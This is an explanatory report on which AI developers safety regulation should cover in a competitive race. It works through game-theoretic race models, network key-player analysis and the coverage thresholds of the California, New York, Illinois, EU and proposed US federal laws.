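# Which AI developers regulation should target in a competitive race

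## Why does it matter which AI developers are regulated?

A law on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has to settle what developers must do, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents, and which developers must do it. Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence. A much larger number of firms, universities and hobbyists build smaller models or adapt the ones that frontier developers publish. It matters whether all of them face the same rules, because they pose different risks and react to one another, so a rule that binds one developer changes the incentives of the others.

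They react because they compete, and safety work takes money and time. Researchers have to look for dangerous behaviour, and a model that fails a test has to be fixed while a rival's model goes on sale. The developer that finishes first can expect the largest share of customers and investment. A race is a competition in which finishing first brings a larger reward and safety work slows a developer down. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* puts the number of such races in the hundreds, some between companies and some between countries, with goals ranging from digital marketing to military hardware.

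A regulator has a limited number of staff who understand how to test a large model, and checking a start-up leaves them less time to check a frontier developer. It also knows less about any model than the company that trained it, and it has less power over developers abroad, even though they compete in the same race. Timing adds to these problems. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can predict a technology's effects well until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change.

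So the regulator has to choose among four possible targets. It can bind only the leader, the developer with the most capable model at a given time. It can bind all frontier developers. It can bind the followers, the developers behind the leader, on the theory that whoever is losing has the most reason to cut corners. Or it can bind most or all developers, including those far from the frontier, which is called broad regulation. Targeted regulation instead binds a small group chosen for its influence on safety. The groups overlap (the company in second place is both a frontier developer and a follower), and existing laws use other criteria to decide whom they cover, such as computing power or revenue.

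Each choice of target carries a risk. Regulating only the leader may let a rival overtake it, while regulating only the followers leaves the most capable model unchecked. Covering everyone stretches the regulator's resources, and Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, warns that heavy rules burden start-ups most and can leave a market to a few big companies. Cimpeanu and colleagues are more hopeful about small targets, and suggest that careful intervention on a minority of developers could change how the rest behave. Much depends on how developers outside the rule respond, which is a matter of their incentives.

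### A race between two developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled these incentives as a simple game in *To regulate or not*, and several later papers use that game as their baseline. They used a model because there was little data on how AI developers trade safety for speed. The 2020 journal version adds that merely believing there is a race can lead developers to neglect precautions, even if there isn't one.

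Two developers compete for a prize B, the reward for reaching supremacy in some area of AI. In each round of development, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1, so a developer that is always safe needs W rounds to finish. Playing UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at speed s, which is greater than 1, so a developer that is always unsafe needs only W/s rounds. Whoever finishes first takes all of B, and if both finish together they split it equally. The developers also earn income in each round from a market worth b, which they split in proportion to their speeds.

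An unsafe developer runs two risks. In any round, it may be caught, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing from the market that round. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. The probability of disaster is p_r for a developer that never takes precautions, and half that for one that skips them half the time.

For example, suppose c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, W = 100 and p_r = 0.5, with a 0.5 chance of detection in each round. Payoffs are averages per round.

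If both developers are safe, each gets half the prize after 100 rounds, which averages 50 a round. Each also gets 2 a round from its half of the market and spends 1 on safety, for a total of 51 a round.

If both developers are unsafe, they finish in about 67 rounds, so half the prize is worth 75 a round. The market adds an average of 1.5 a round after losses from detection, for a total of 76.5. A disaster destroys this half the time, so the expected payoff is about 38 a round.

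If only one developer is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, and earns about 1.2 from the market. The risk of disaster halves this total to about 76. The safe rival gets none of the prize and ends up with 1.8, which is its market earnings minus the cost of safety.

| One developer's average payoff per round | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Plays SAFE | 51 | 1.8 |
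| Plays UNSAFE | 75.6 | 38.25 |

UNSAFE has the higher payoff in both columns. Against a safe rival, it yields 76 while SAFE yields 51. Against an unsafe rival, it yields 38 while SAFE yields almost nothing. Both developers therefore play UNSAFE and get 38 each, although both would prefer the 51 they would get if both played SAFE. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither developer is reckless or ill-informed.

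The same table shows why the choice of target matters. If a rule forces one developer to play SAFE and leaves the other free, the free developer still does best by playing UNSAFE. Its payoff doubles from 38 to 76, while the bound developer's falls from 38 to 1.8. There is now one risk-taker instead of two, which helps somewhat, but the risk-taker wins the race. A common rule, which binds every developer competing at the frontier to one limit at the same time, gives each of them 51. In this game, both developers would vote for the common rule, and each would lobby against a rule that covered only itself.

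### When the conflict arises

How widely this result holds depends mostly on p_r and s. In the example, the prize is worth 100 a round and the whole market only 4, so the market and the cost of safety hardly affect the comparison. Two safe developers each receive half the prize at normal speed, while two unsafe developers receive the same shares s times as fast, but only if they escape disaster, and their chance of escaping is 1 − p_r. Mutual safety is therefore better for both when (1 − p_r) × s is less than 1, which means p_r must be above 1 − 1/s. If s is 1.5, p_r must be above 0.33.

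To model what developers actually do, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 virtual developers that imitate each other rather than calculate their best move. Each developer occasionally compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy the strategy that earns more, with some random error. When two strategies compete, the one that earns more against an even mix of both is more likely to take over. Economists call that strategy risk-dominant. In a short race, SAFE is risk-dominant only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 here.

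When the risk to a developer's own gains is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they end up being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Above 0.78, the risk is so large that developers become safe without regulation. Below 0.33, developers choose to be unsafe and are better off for it. The model gives no reason to reverse developers' behaviour in either of these outer regions. Han reports that in a later version of the game, sanctioning all unsafe behaviour, whatever the level of risk, reduced unsafe play in the dilemma zone but also suppressed fast development at low risk, where developers had been gaining from it.

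Regulating a single developer could be enough in one part of the dilemma zone but not in the rest. With the figures above, UNSAFE stops being the best answer to a safe rival once p_r passes about 0.66. At a p_r of 0.7, for example, a lone unsafe developer expects about 45 a round, less than the 51 it would get by staying safe alongside its rival. It may still choose UNSAFE for fear that its rival will, since staying safe would then get it 1.8 instead of 23. A firm guarantee that one developer will stay safe removes that fear and gives the other reason to follow. Below 0.66, the guarantee doesn't have this effect, because the free developer gains by exploiting it. A p_r of 0.66 is a very high chance of ruin, so binding one developer is enough only in a narrow band of extreme risk.

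More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers in the race, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower boundary stays the same. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins the race.

Developers also cannot easily police each other in a short race. Han and colleagues also tested a conditional strategy, which plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. This strategy leaves the boundaries unchanged, even though similar reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, because a developer that waits to see its rival cut corners is already a round behind and the rival wins the prize.

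### Short races and long races

All of this assumes the prize is close. If the race lasts a million rounds instead of 100, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, while the market still pays 4. Developers then earn mostly from their current products, so detection hurts them.

If every other number stays the same, including a p_r of 0.5, the dilemma disappears. A safe developer facing a safe rival earns about 1.0 a round and would earn 0.6 by switching to UNSAFE. Facing an unsafe rival, it earns 1.8 by staying safe and would earn 0.75 by switching. Each developer therefore does better by staying safe whatever its rival does, and both earn more when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

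If p_r falls to 0.2, each developer's interest again conflicts with their joint interest, this time in the opposite direction. SAFE is still each developer's best choice whatever the rival does, but two unsafe developers would now earn 1.2 each, compared with 1.0 each for two safe ones. By the model's measure, the developers are too cautious. Han and colleagues conclude that in this part of a long race a regulator should encourage risk-taking, for example by relaxing its monitoring. Where the probability of disaster is higher, they find that a moderate level of monitoring gives developers the highest average payoff.

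Short and long races also call for different regulatory tools. Detecting unsafe products is a strong deterrent in a long race because it takes away the income that developers depend on, but it has little effect in a short one. Suppose an inspector in the original example catches every unsafe product in every round. The lone unsafe developer loses its market income and its payoff drops from 75.6 to 75, still far above the 51 it would get from safety. Han and colleagues show in an extension that even excluding a detected developer from the market for many rounds does not help. In a short race, a penalty changes a developer's choice only if it affects the prize itself or slows the developer down. Han and colleagues therefore single out control of development speed in short races and monitoring in long ones.

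The paper finds it somewhat reassuring that a regulator needs to know only whether the race will end early or late, not the exact date. Even that may be hard to judge, because expert opinion on the timescale varies widely from one area of AI to another. The paper also concedes that something as broad as human-level AI would probably require several races, running at different speeds, which its model treats as one.

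### Whose losses the game counts

The figures depend heavily on measuring payoffs as averages per round, which makes the same prize count for more when it comes sooner. In the short race with a p_r of 0.2, developers do better per round if both are unsafe, averaging 61 each instead of 51. Over the whole race, though, each would expect about 4,080 if both are unsafe and 5,100 if both are safe. The per-round advantage comes entirely from finishing a third earlier, which matters to a developer with another race to run but perhaps not to one that only wants the prize. Even in the worked example, a lone unsafe developer's expected total is 5,040, slightly less than it would get if both were safe.

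A safe developer also gets none of the prize, B, when its unsafe rival has a disaster. If it could still collect B, its payoff against an unsafe rival in the worked example would rise from 1.8 to about 52, and staying safe would be better than becoming unsafe too. It is hard to know in advance whether a careful company would inherit the market after a competitor's accident. The accident might as easily turn customers and governments against the whole industry.

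The most important limit is that, in the basic game, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which loses its own gains. Users and bystanders are not players. Social welfare in the paper means the average payoff of the developers, and where unsafe development is described as the preferred collective outcome, it is the developers who prefer it. At a p_r of 0.2 in the short race, they prefer speed despite a one-in-five chance of disaster. People who would be exposed to the disaster but have no share in the prize are unlikely to agree.

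The paper also tests a version in which a disaster takes some or all of a safe rival's payoff, and reports that the boundaries in a short race stay the same. This result offers limited reassurance, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has only 1.8 to lose in the example, so taking it away changes almost nothing, and the model still leaves out harm to the public. Other models assume a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer creates and everyone bears.

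There is a case for counting only developers' own losses. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, argue that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and their immediate users. They contrast this with climate change, where everyone shares the risk, and with nuclear weapons, whose owners are less exposed to accidental harm from their own arsenals. If so, self-interest gives developers a reason to be careful. But the harm could spread to the public, and a company can lose no more than it has. Counting the public's losses would not change each developer's temptation to neglect safety, but it would lower the level of risk at which mutual safety becomes the better outcome. The range of risk in which developers' choices conflict with the common interest would then begin below 0.33, or close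 to zero for a large enough disaster.

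## What makes one developer's behaviour matter more than another's?

The two developers in Han and colleagues' race are identical, so it doesn't matter which one a rule binds. Real developers differ in at least four ways that affect safety: how dangerous their own models are, how much their choices change what rivals do, how widely people use their products or released models, and how readily they skip precautions. A company can rank high on one of these and low on the rest.

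The danger of a developer's own models depends largely on how capable they are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models frontier developers racing through a short period of very fast progress, and divides the risk of catastrophe into two parts. One grows with each month that a model of a given capability is in use. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both as it accumulates, so a developer that reaches a given capability late runs a lower monthly risk at that level than the first to reach it. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total risk at full speed comes from the upper half of the capability range. That share is a guess, but if it is roughly right, most of the danger comes from the leader and perhaps one or two companies close behind.

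Ranking developers by how widely their models are used can give a different order from other measures. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of corporate spending on large language models in 2025 at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, which leaves 12% for everyone else. In 2023, OpenAI had 50% and Anthropic 12%. These figures exclude the general public and people who run a model on their own machines after its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

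*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that releases its model weights, stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not serve the demand. A shortage of computers limits how many customers Moonshot can serve, but not how many people elsewhere can copy the weights. A company can also correct or withdraw a service it runs, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

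A tendency to cut corners matters in proportion to the other three factors. A small lapse at a company with a very capable model can do much more damage than a careless developer with a weak model and few users. Carelessness is also hard to see from outside, and researchers disagree about whether leaders or followers are more prone to it.

### How individual efforts add up

Which of these differences matters most depends on how the developers' individual levels of safety combine into overall safety. Economists treat this as a question about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. They usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also equal the smallest contribution or the largest. If x_i is what person i contributes and X is the amount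 everyone enjoys, the three rules are X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n, X = min x_i and X = max x_i. A charity's income is the sum of its donations. A sea wall is only as good as its lowest stretch when each farm along the coast maintains its own section. A search for a vaccine succeeds if the best team succeeds.

Some harms, such as automated fraud and biased loan decisions, grow with use and roughly add up across developers, so each developer's care matters in proportion to how much its models are used. On the spending figures above, a rule for three companies would cover 88% of corporate use, and extending it to all the others would add at most 12%. That favours regulating only a few companies, though the 12% might grow. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the same three categories to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* and warn that developers may move their work to places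 with lighter rules.

A catastrophe that any single developer could cause is closer to the weakest-effort case. Blomquist and colleagues compare unsafe development to infectious disease, which can start anywhere and cross borders, so monitoring has to reach every place where development happens. Misuse is similar. Someone who wants help building a weapon will look for the least guarded model that is good enough, and strong safeguards on other models won't stop him. The risk depends on the weakest effort among developers whose models could do the harm, so regulators need to cover all of them but have no reason to inspect a hobbyist whose model couldn't. If a capability becomes cheaper to build, the number of developers to cover will grow.

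In Gan's model, an accident at any developer destroys what all of them stand to gain, so the total risk of catastrophe is higher than the risk from the most dangerous developer alone. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 27%, and making one of them perfectly safe lowers it only to 19%. If one developer instead has a 30% chance and the other two have 1% each, the combined risk is 31%. Bringing the careless developer up to the standard of the others cuts this to 3%, while making both careful developers perfectly safe still leaves 30%. Regulating only one developer therefore works very well if it is far more dangerous than the rest and the regulator can identify it. If all the developers are about equally dangerous, each one left unregulated still contributes its full share of the risk.

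*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which only the winner's level of safety matters. Each developer chooses a level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it is first to build an AI that transforms society. In such a race, regulation should target the eventual winner, but nobody can identify it in advance. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers, so a rule that named today's leader might soon bind the wrong company. A rule covering every developer with a realistic chance of finishing first would be safer.

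Safety research comes closest to the best-effort case. If one developer finds a reliable way to check what a model will do and publishes it, the others can use it, and weaker attempts elsewhere add little. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, and suggest concentrating resources on a few such problems. On this view, a regulator should press the companies with the strongest researchers and would gain almost nothing by making every start-up run a safety lab.

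Those companies may not do the research unprompted. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride most when only the best effort counts, since each can wait for somebody else, and least when the weakest effort counts, since anyone who shirks also gets less of the good. Their experiments strongly confirmed both predictions. In a race, however, a developer may accept less safety for everyone, itself included, in return for a better chance of winning, so the second result offers only limited reassurance about catastrophic risk.

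Best-effort research has two further complications. First, Blomquist and colleagues point out that better tools for understanding a model can also help people build riskier ones, so the developer that contributes most to safety may also speed up the race. Second, a published method protects only where developers use it, and getting every capable developer to adopt it is again a weakest-effort problem.

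### Finding the key player

Adding up efforts in this way leaves out a developer's influence on its rivals. Economists study this kind of influence with networks. In *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) asked which member of a network a planner should remove to reduce total activity the most, and called that member the key player. Their method also applies to an AI race, though the paper is not about AI.

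Suppose each developer's speed equals its own incentive to speed, plus d times the combined speed of its direct competitors. The number d is its response to rivals. If d is positive, developers match one another, so when one slows down its competitors slow down too. If d is negative, they offset one another, so when one slows down its competitors speed up. Writing this for all developers at once and solving for speed gives

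x = (I − dG)^-1 a

Here x lists the developers' speeds and a lists their own incentives. G is a table with a 1 wherever two developers compete directly and a 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

When every a equals 1, x gives each developer's centrality. Centrality counts the developer itself plus all the routes by which a change at that developer spreads through the network, including routes that lead back to it. Longer routes count for less because each step multiplies the effect by d again. A developer's centrality is also the amount by which total speed falls for each unit by which a regulator lowers that developer's incentive.

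Take a hub, a developer with far more competitive links than the average, that competes directly with three others. The three do not compete directly with each other, and every a equals 1. (Cimpeanu and colleagues have simulated AI races on larger networks.)

If d is 0.3 and the regulator slows the hub by one unit, the other three developers slow by 0.3 each, or 0.9 together. The hub then slows by a further 0.27, the others by another 0.243 between them, and so on. The total slowdown is 1 + 0.9 + 0.27 + 0.243 + …, which comes to 2.60. Slowing any one of the other three by one unit gives a total of 1.78, so restraining the hub has a larger effect.

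If d is −0.3, the other three developers speed up by a combined 0.9 when the hub slows by 1, which cancels most of the slowdown. The series becomes 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 − 0.243 + …, which totals only 0.14, so restraining the hub does almost nothing in this case. The total for each of the others is 0.96.

| | Rivals match (d = 0.3) | Rivals offset (d = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's centrality | 2.60 | 0.14 |
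| Centrality of each other developer | 1.78 | 0.96 |
| Total speed with no rule | 7.95 | 3.01 |
| Total speed if the hub stops | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total speed if one other developer stops | 5.12 | 2.20 |

The bottom rows show what happens if a regulator halts a developer. Halting the hub removes more than half of all speed in the network when rivals match, but less than 1% when they offset. In the offsetting case, halting one of the smaller-looking developers removes about a quarter.

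The hub in the offsetting case is slow because its rivals' speed discourages it, but stopping a faster hub also has little effect on total speed. Doubling the hub's own incentive to 2 makes it nearly three times as fast as any other developer, yet stopping it reduces total speed only from 3.15 to 3.00, because the other three speed up enough to replace nearly all of the lost speed. A regulator therefore needs to know how rivals respond as well as which developer is biggest.

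Even when rivals match each other, the most active developer may not be the key player, the one whose removal lowers total activity most. Removing a developer also cuts the routes that run through it, so Ballester and colleagues rank members by a second measure, intercentrality. This is a member's centrality squared, divided by the weighted count of routes that start and end at that member, including a route of length zero, which counts as 1. In their example, a go-between connects two groups of five, with links to two members of each group. At a response of 0.2, the four members linked to the go-between are the most active, with a centrality of 9.17 compared with 8.33 for the go-between. Yet removing the go-between lowers total activity by 41.7, while removing one of the four lowers it by 40.3. At a weaker response of 0.1, removing one of the four lowers it more. A developer that competes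 in two otherwise separate markets, say the American and the Chinese, could likewise matter more than a faster one that competes in only one.

Ballester and colleagues define centrality for cases where people match each other, doing more when their neighbours do more. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) uses the same formula but also covers cases where people offset each other, doing less when their neighbours do more. Its planner has a limited budget for changing people's incentives, and the cost of each change rises with the square of its size. When people match each other, the planner does best to push everyone's incentives in the same direction, and to push hardest on the best-connected members. When people offset each other, pushing two neighbours in the same direction wastes money because each change partly undoes the other, so the planner treats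 neighbours differently.

Galeotti and colleagues' planner aims to maximise the combined welfare of the people in the network, rather than to slow a race. A regulator that faced the same costs but wanted only to reduce total speed would divide its effort in proportion to centrality. In the matching example, it would put about one and a half times as much effort into the hub as into each of the other developers. In the offsetting example, it would put seven times as much effort into each of the others as into the hub. In both examples, regulating only the hub is not the best policy unless each extra developer is costly to regulate.

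The formula simplifies by giving every developer the same d and by counting a unit of speed as equally harmful wherever it occurs, which leaves out the differences in danger and reach described above. It also stops working if matching is too strong. In the hub example, once d passes about 0.58, each round of responses is larger than the last and speeds grow without limit.

### Whether rivals match or offset

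Theory does not settle the sign of d. In the short race between two developers, the free one either ignored its rival's caution or matched it, depending on the risk of disaster. Gan's model also allows offsetting. In that model, each developer has a business worth B, which it loses in a catastrophe, and a chance of winning a prize worth Π.

When one of three equal developers slows down, the other two's chances of winning rise from a third towards a half. This gives them more reason to speed up, because an extra month's lead changes the odds most when they are near a half. But it also gives them more reason to be cautious, because a developer that already expects to win more has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan shows that, for a small slowdown, the rivals slow down too when the ratio of the prize to the business, Π/B, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. With two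 developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business, and with five more than 15 times. In this model, the more developers there are at the frontier, the less likely they are to follow one that holds back.

Gan's main example has three developers and a prize worth exactly 3 times the business, so a small slowdown by one developer produces no response from the others. But if one developer almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power they use for such research from 50% to 35%. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from real companies.

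A developer's position in the race may matter too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reviews some older models of patent races in which laggards give up when they fall too far behind, so slowing the leader could bring them back into the race. The paper's own model assumes that rivals see a developer's progress only after a delay, when it deploys what it has built. If so, a developer could slow down for months before its rivals noticed and could do the same.

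A limited search found no estimate of how much any real AI developer changes its speed or safety work in response to another. The closest evidence is about customers. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and finds that some new models mainly attract new users while others mainly take users from competitors. Such data could help fill in G by showing which developers compete directly, but they don't measure d. Some of the links between developers may also be weak. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of corporate teams changed provider in the past year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used.

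Release dates are at best weak evidence of how one developer affects another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures how many months pass between advances on standard tests at eight frontier developers. If two of them advance at a similar pace, they may be responding to each other, or they may be buying the same new chips at the same time. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index of model quality. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold finished models in reserve until a rival releases one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* considers the sequence consistent with this but notes that no public evidence confirms it. Training a frontier model takes more than a few days, so Kimi K3 may have affected when Claude Opus 5 was released but could hardly have affected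 its development. To estimate d, researchers would have to see what a developer does with its research budget and testing schedule after a rival slows down for an unrelated reason, such as a chip shortage, and companies seldom publish either.

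## Which developers do existing laws cover, and are they the right ones?

Officials cannot easily observe how dangerous a developer's models are, how strongly rivals react to it or how readily it skips precautions. A company also needs to know whether a law applies to it before it starts training, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers therefore write a coverage test to decide which developers a law binds. In laws on frontier AI, this test usually starts with a compute threshold, a minimum number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Some laws also test the developer's revenue.

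### American state laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sorts developers into two tiers. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has used that much computing power to train such a model, or has started to, so a start-up that downloads a frontier model and adapts it with little computing power seems to fall outside the law. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

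Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for the public, and report regularly to the state on the risks of models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

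The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. Legislators acknowledged in the final text that smaller companies behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left them to future legislation.

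New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same definitions. The amending bill is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large ones must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the clause on fines, which sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the Act, but they face no fine under that clause if they ignore them.

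New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. The Act also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output and can come close to its abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amended definition of a frontier model leaves out distillation. These changes matter most for a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which could have been a large developer under the first version but cannot be one now.

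Illinois has gone furthest in the duties it would place on developers, but its bill, SB 315, applies only to the very largest. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the bill combines the transparency rules of the other two states with independent audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Illinois House passed it unanimously in 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it.

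### The European test

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up above the threshold has the same basic duties as Google.

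The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should consider, which include computing power, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on capability tests, and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Of the four laws, only this one takes direct account of how many people use a model.

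The Act can also cover a company that modifies somebody else's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the company as the developer of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few start-ups could afford to modify a frontier model so heavily.

| Law | Coverage test | Heavier duties | Developers probably covered |
|---|---|---|---|
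| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, and over $500m revenue for the heavier duties | Public safety plan, risk summaries, reports on internal use | Five to eight large ones |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Much the same companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | The very largest developers | The same kind of transparency, plus independent audits | Much the same companies |
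| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Testing, reducing systemic risks, incident reports, security | More companies, including some without large revenues |

The estimate for California comes from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, which names OpenAI among the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are other obvious candidates. Brookings also says that no existing model has passed 10^26 operations. That cannot be right if the law covers anyone, because a large frontier developer must first qualify as a frontier developer, a category defined by that threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, used well over 10^26 operations.

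The EU's test covers more developers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models worldwide trained with more than 10^25 operations. The number of developers was smaller, because several of the models came from the same few companies. The Act also applies only to models on the EU market.

### The dispute over a federal line

Congress had still passed no equivalent law by autumn 2026. On 16 October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed a Politico report that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. By the next day David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had attacked the draft for treating models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He wrote in a post that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill "will eventually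 sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks called the bill "Anthropic-written", and Anthropic agrees. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translates Anthropic's policy proposals into legislative language and was shared with a small number of congressional offices. His statement appears in thezvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

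A rough calculation supports Sacks's point about the compute threshold. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a start-up with substantial venture funding could pay. If computing power became 30% cheaper each year, the same run would cost about $5 million after three years. A run of 10^26 operations costs ten times as much, or $140 million today, which is still more than most start-ups could pay. These figures cover only the final training run, not staff, experiments or failed attempts.

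However, a start-up that crosses a compute threshold may still be exempt if the law also has a financial test. The bill grew out of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a company that trains very large models only if it also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill keeps that condition for all its duties, it would not cover a start-up with a $14 million model, but Sacks's objection stands if the bill drops the condition or applies it only to the heaviest duties.

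Cimino responded to four criticisms of the bill, none of which concerned its compute threshold. They were about overriding state laws, the government's power to block a model, how much harm would justify blocking one, and whether the draft took account of the summer's accidents. He promised revisions on several of these points. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

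Most of the other critics thought the bill too weak. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable". He considered it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum analysis, the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must have a licensed outside body assess them continuously. The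 top tier would contain roughly five companies.

The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier fixes a gap in an earlier House proposal, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft applied a revenue threshold even to ordinary frontier developers. A well-funded lab with no revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without any duties under that draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would at least have to report incidents, but it would still avoid the audit if the middle tier covers only developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold.

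Part of the disagreement is over what "frontier" means. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability. He objected to having evaluators police competitors who are not at the frontier. On that view, it might be right to cover only those two companies, which would leave out Google despite its large share of corporate spending.

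### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law target large AI companies rather than particular models, and regulate the companies' activities as a whole. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and suggest that a law could instead count only spending on computing power, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

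Ball and Ramakrishnan draw the idea from finance. American regulators approve a new drug as a product, because drugs are developed slowly and a pill that has left the factory doesn't become more dangerous when the company's management gets worse. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking, because a developer keeps changing the software around its models and has to keep watching for new attacks.

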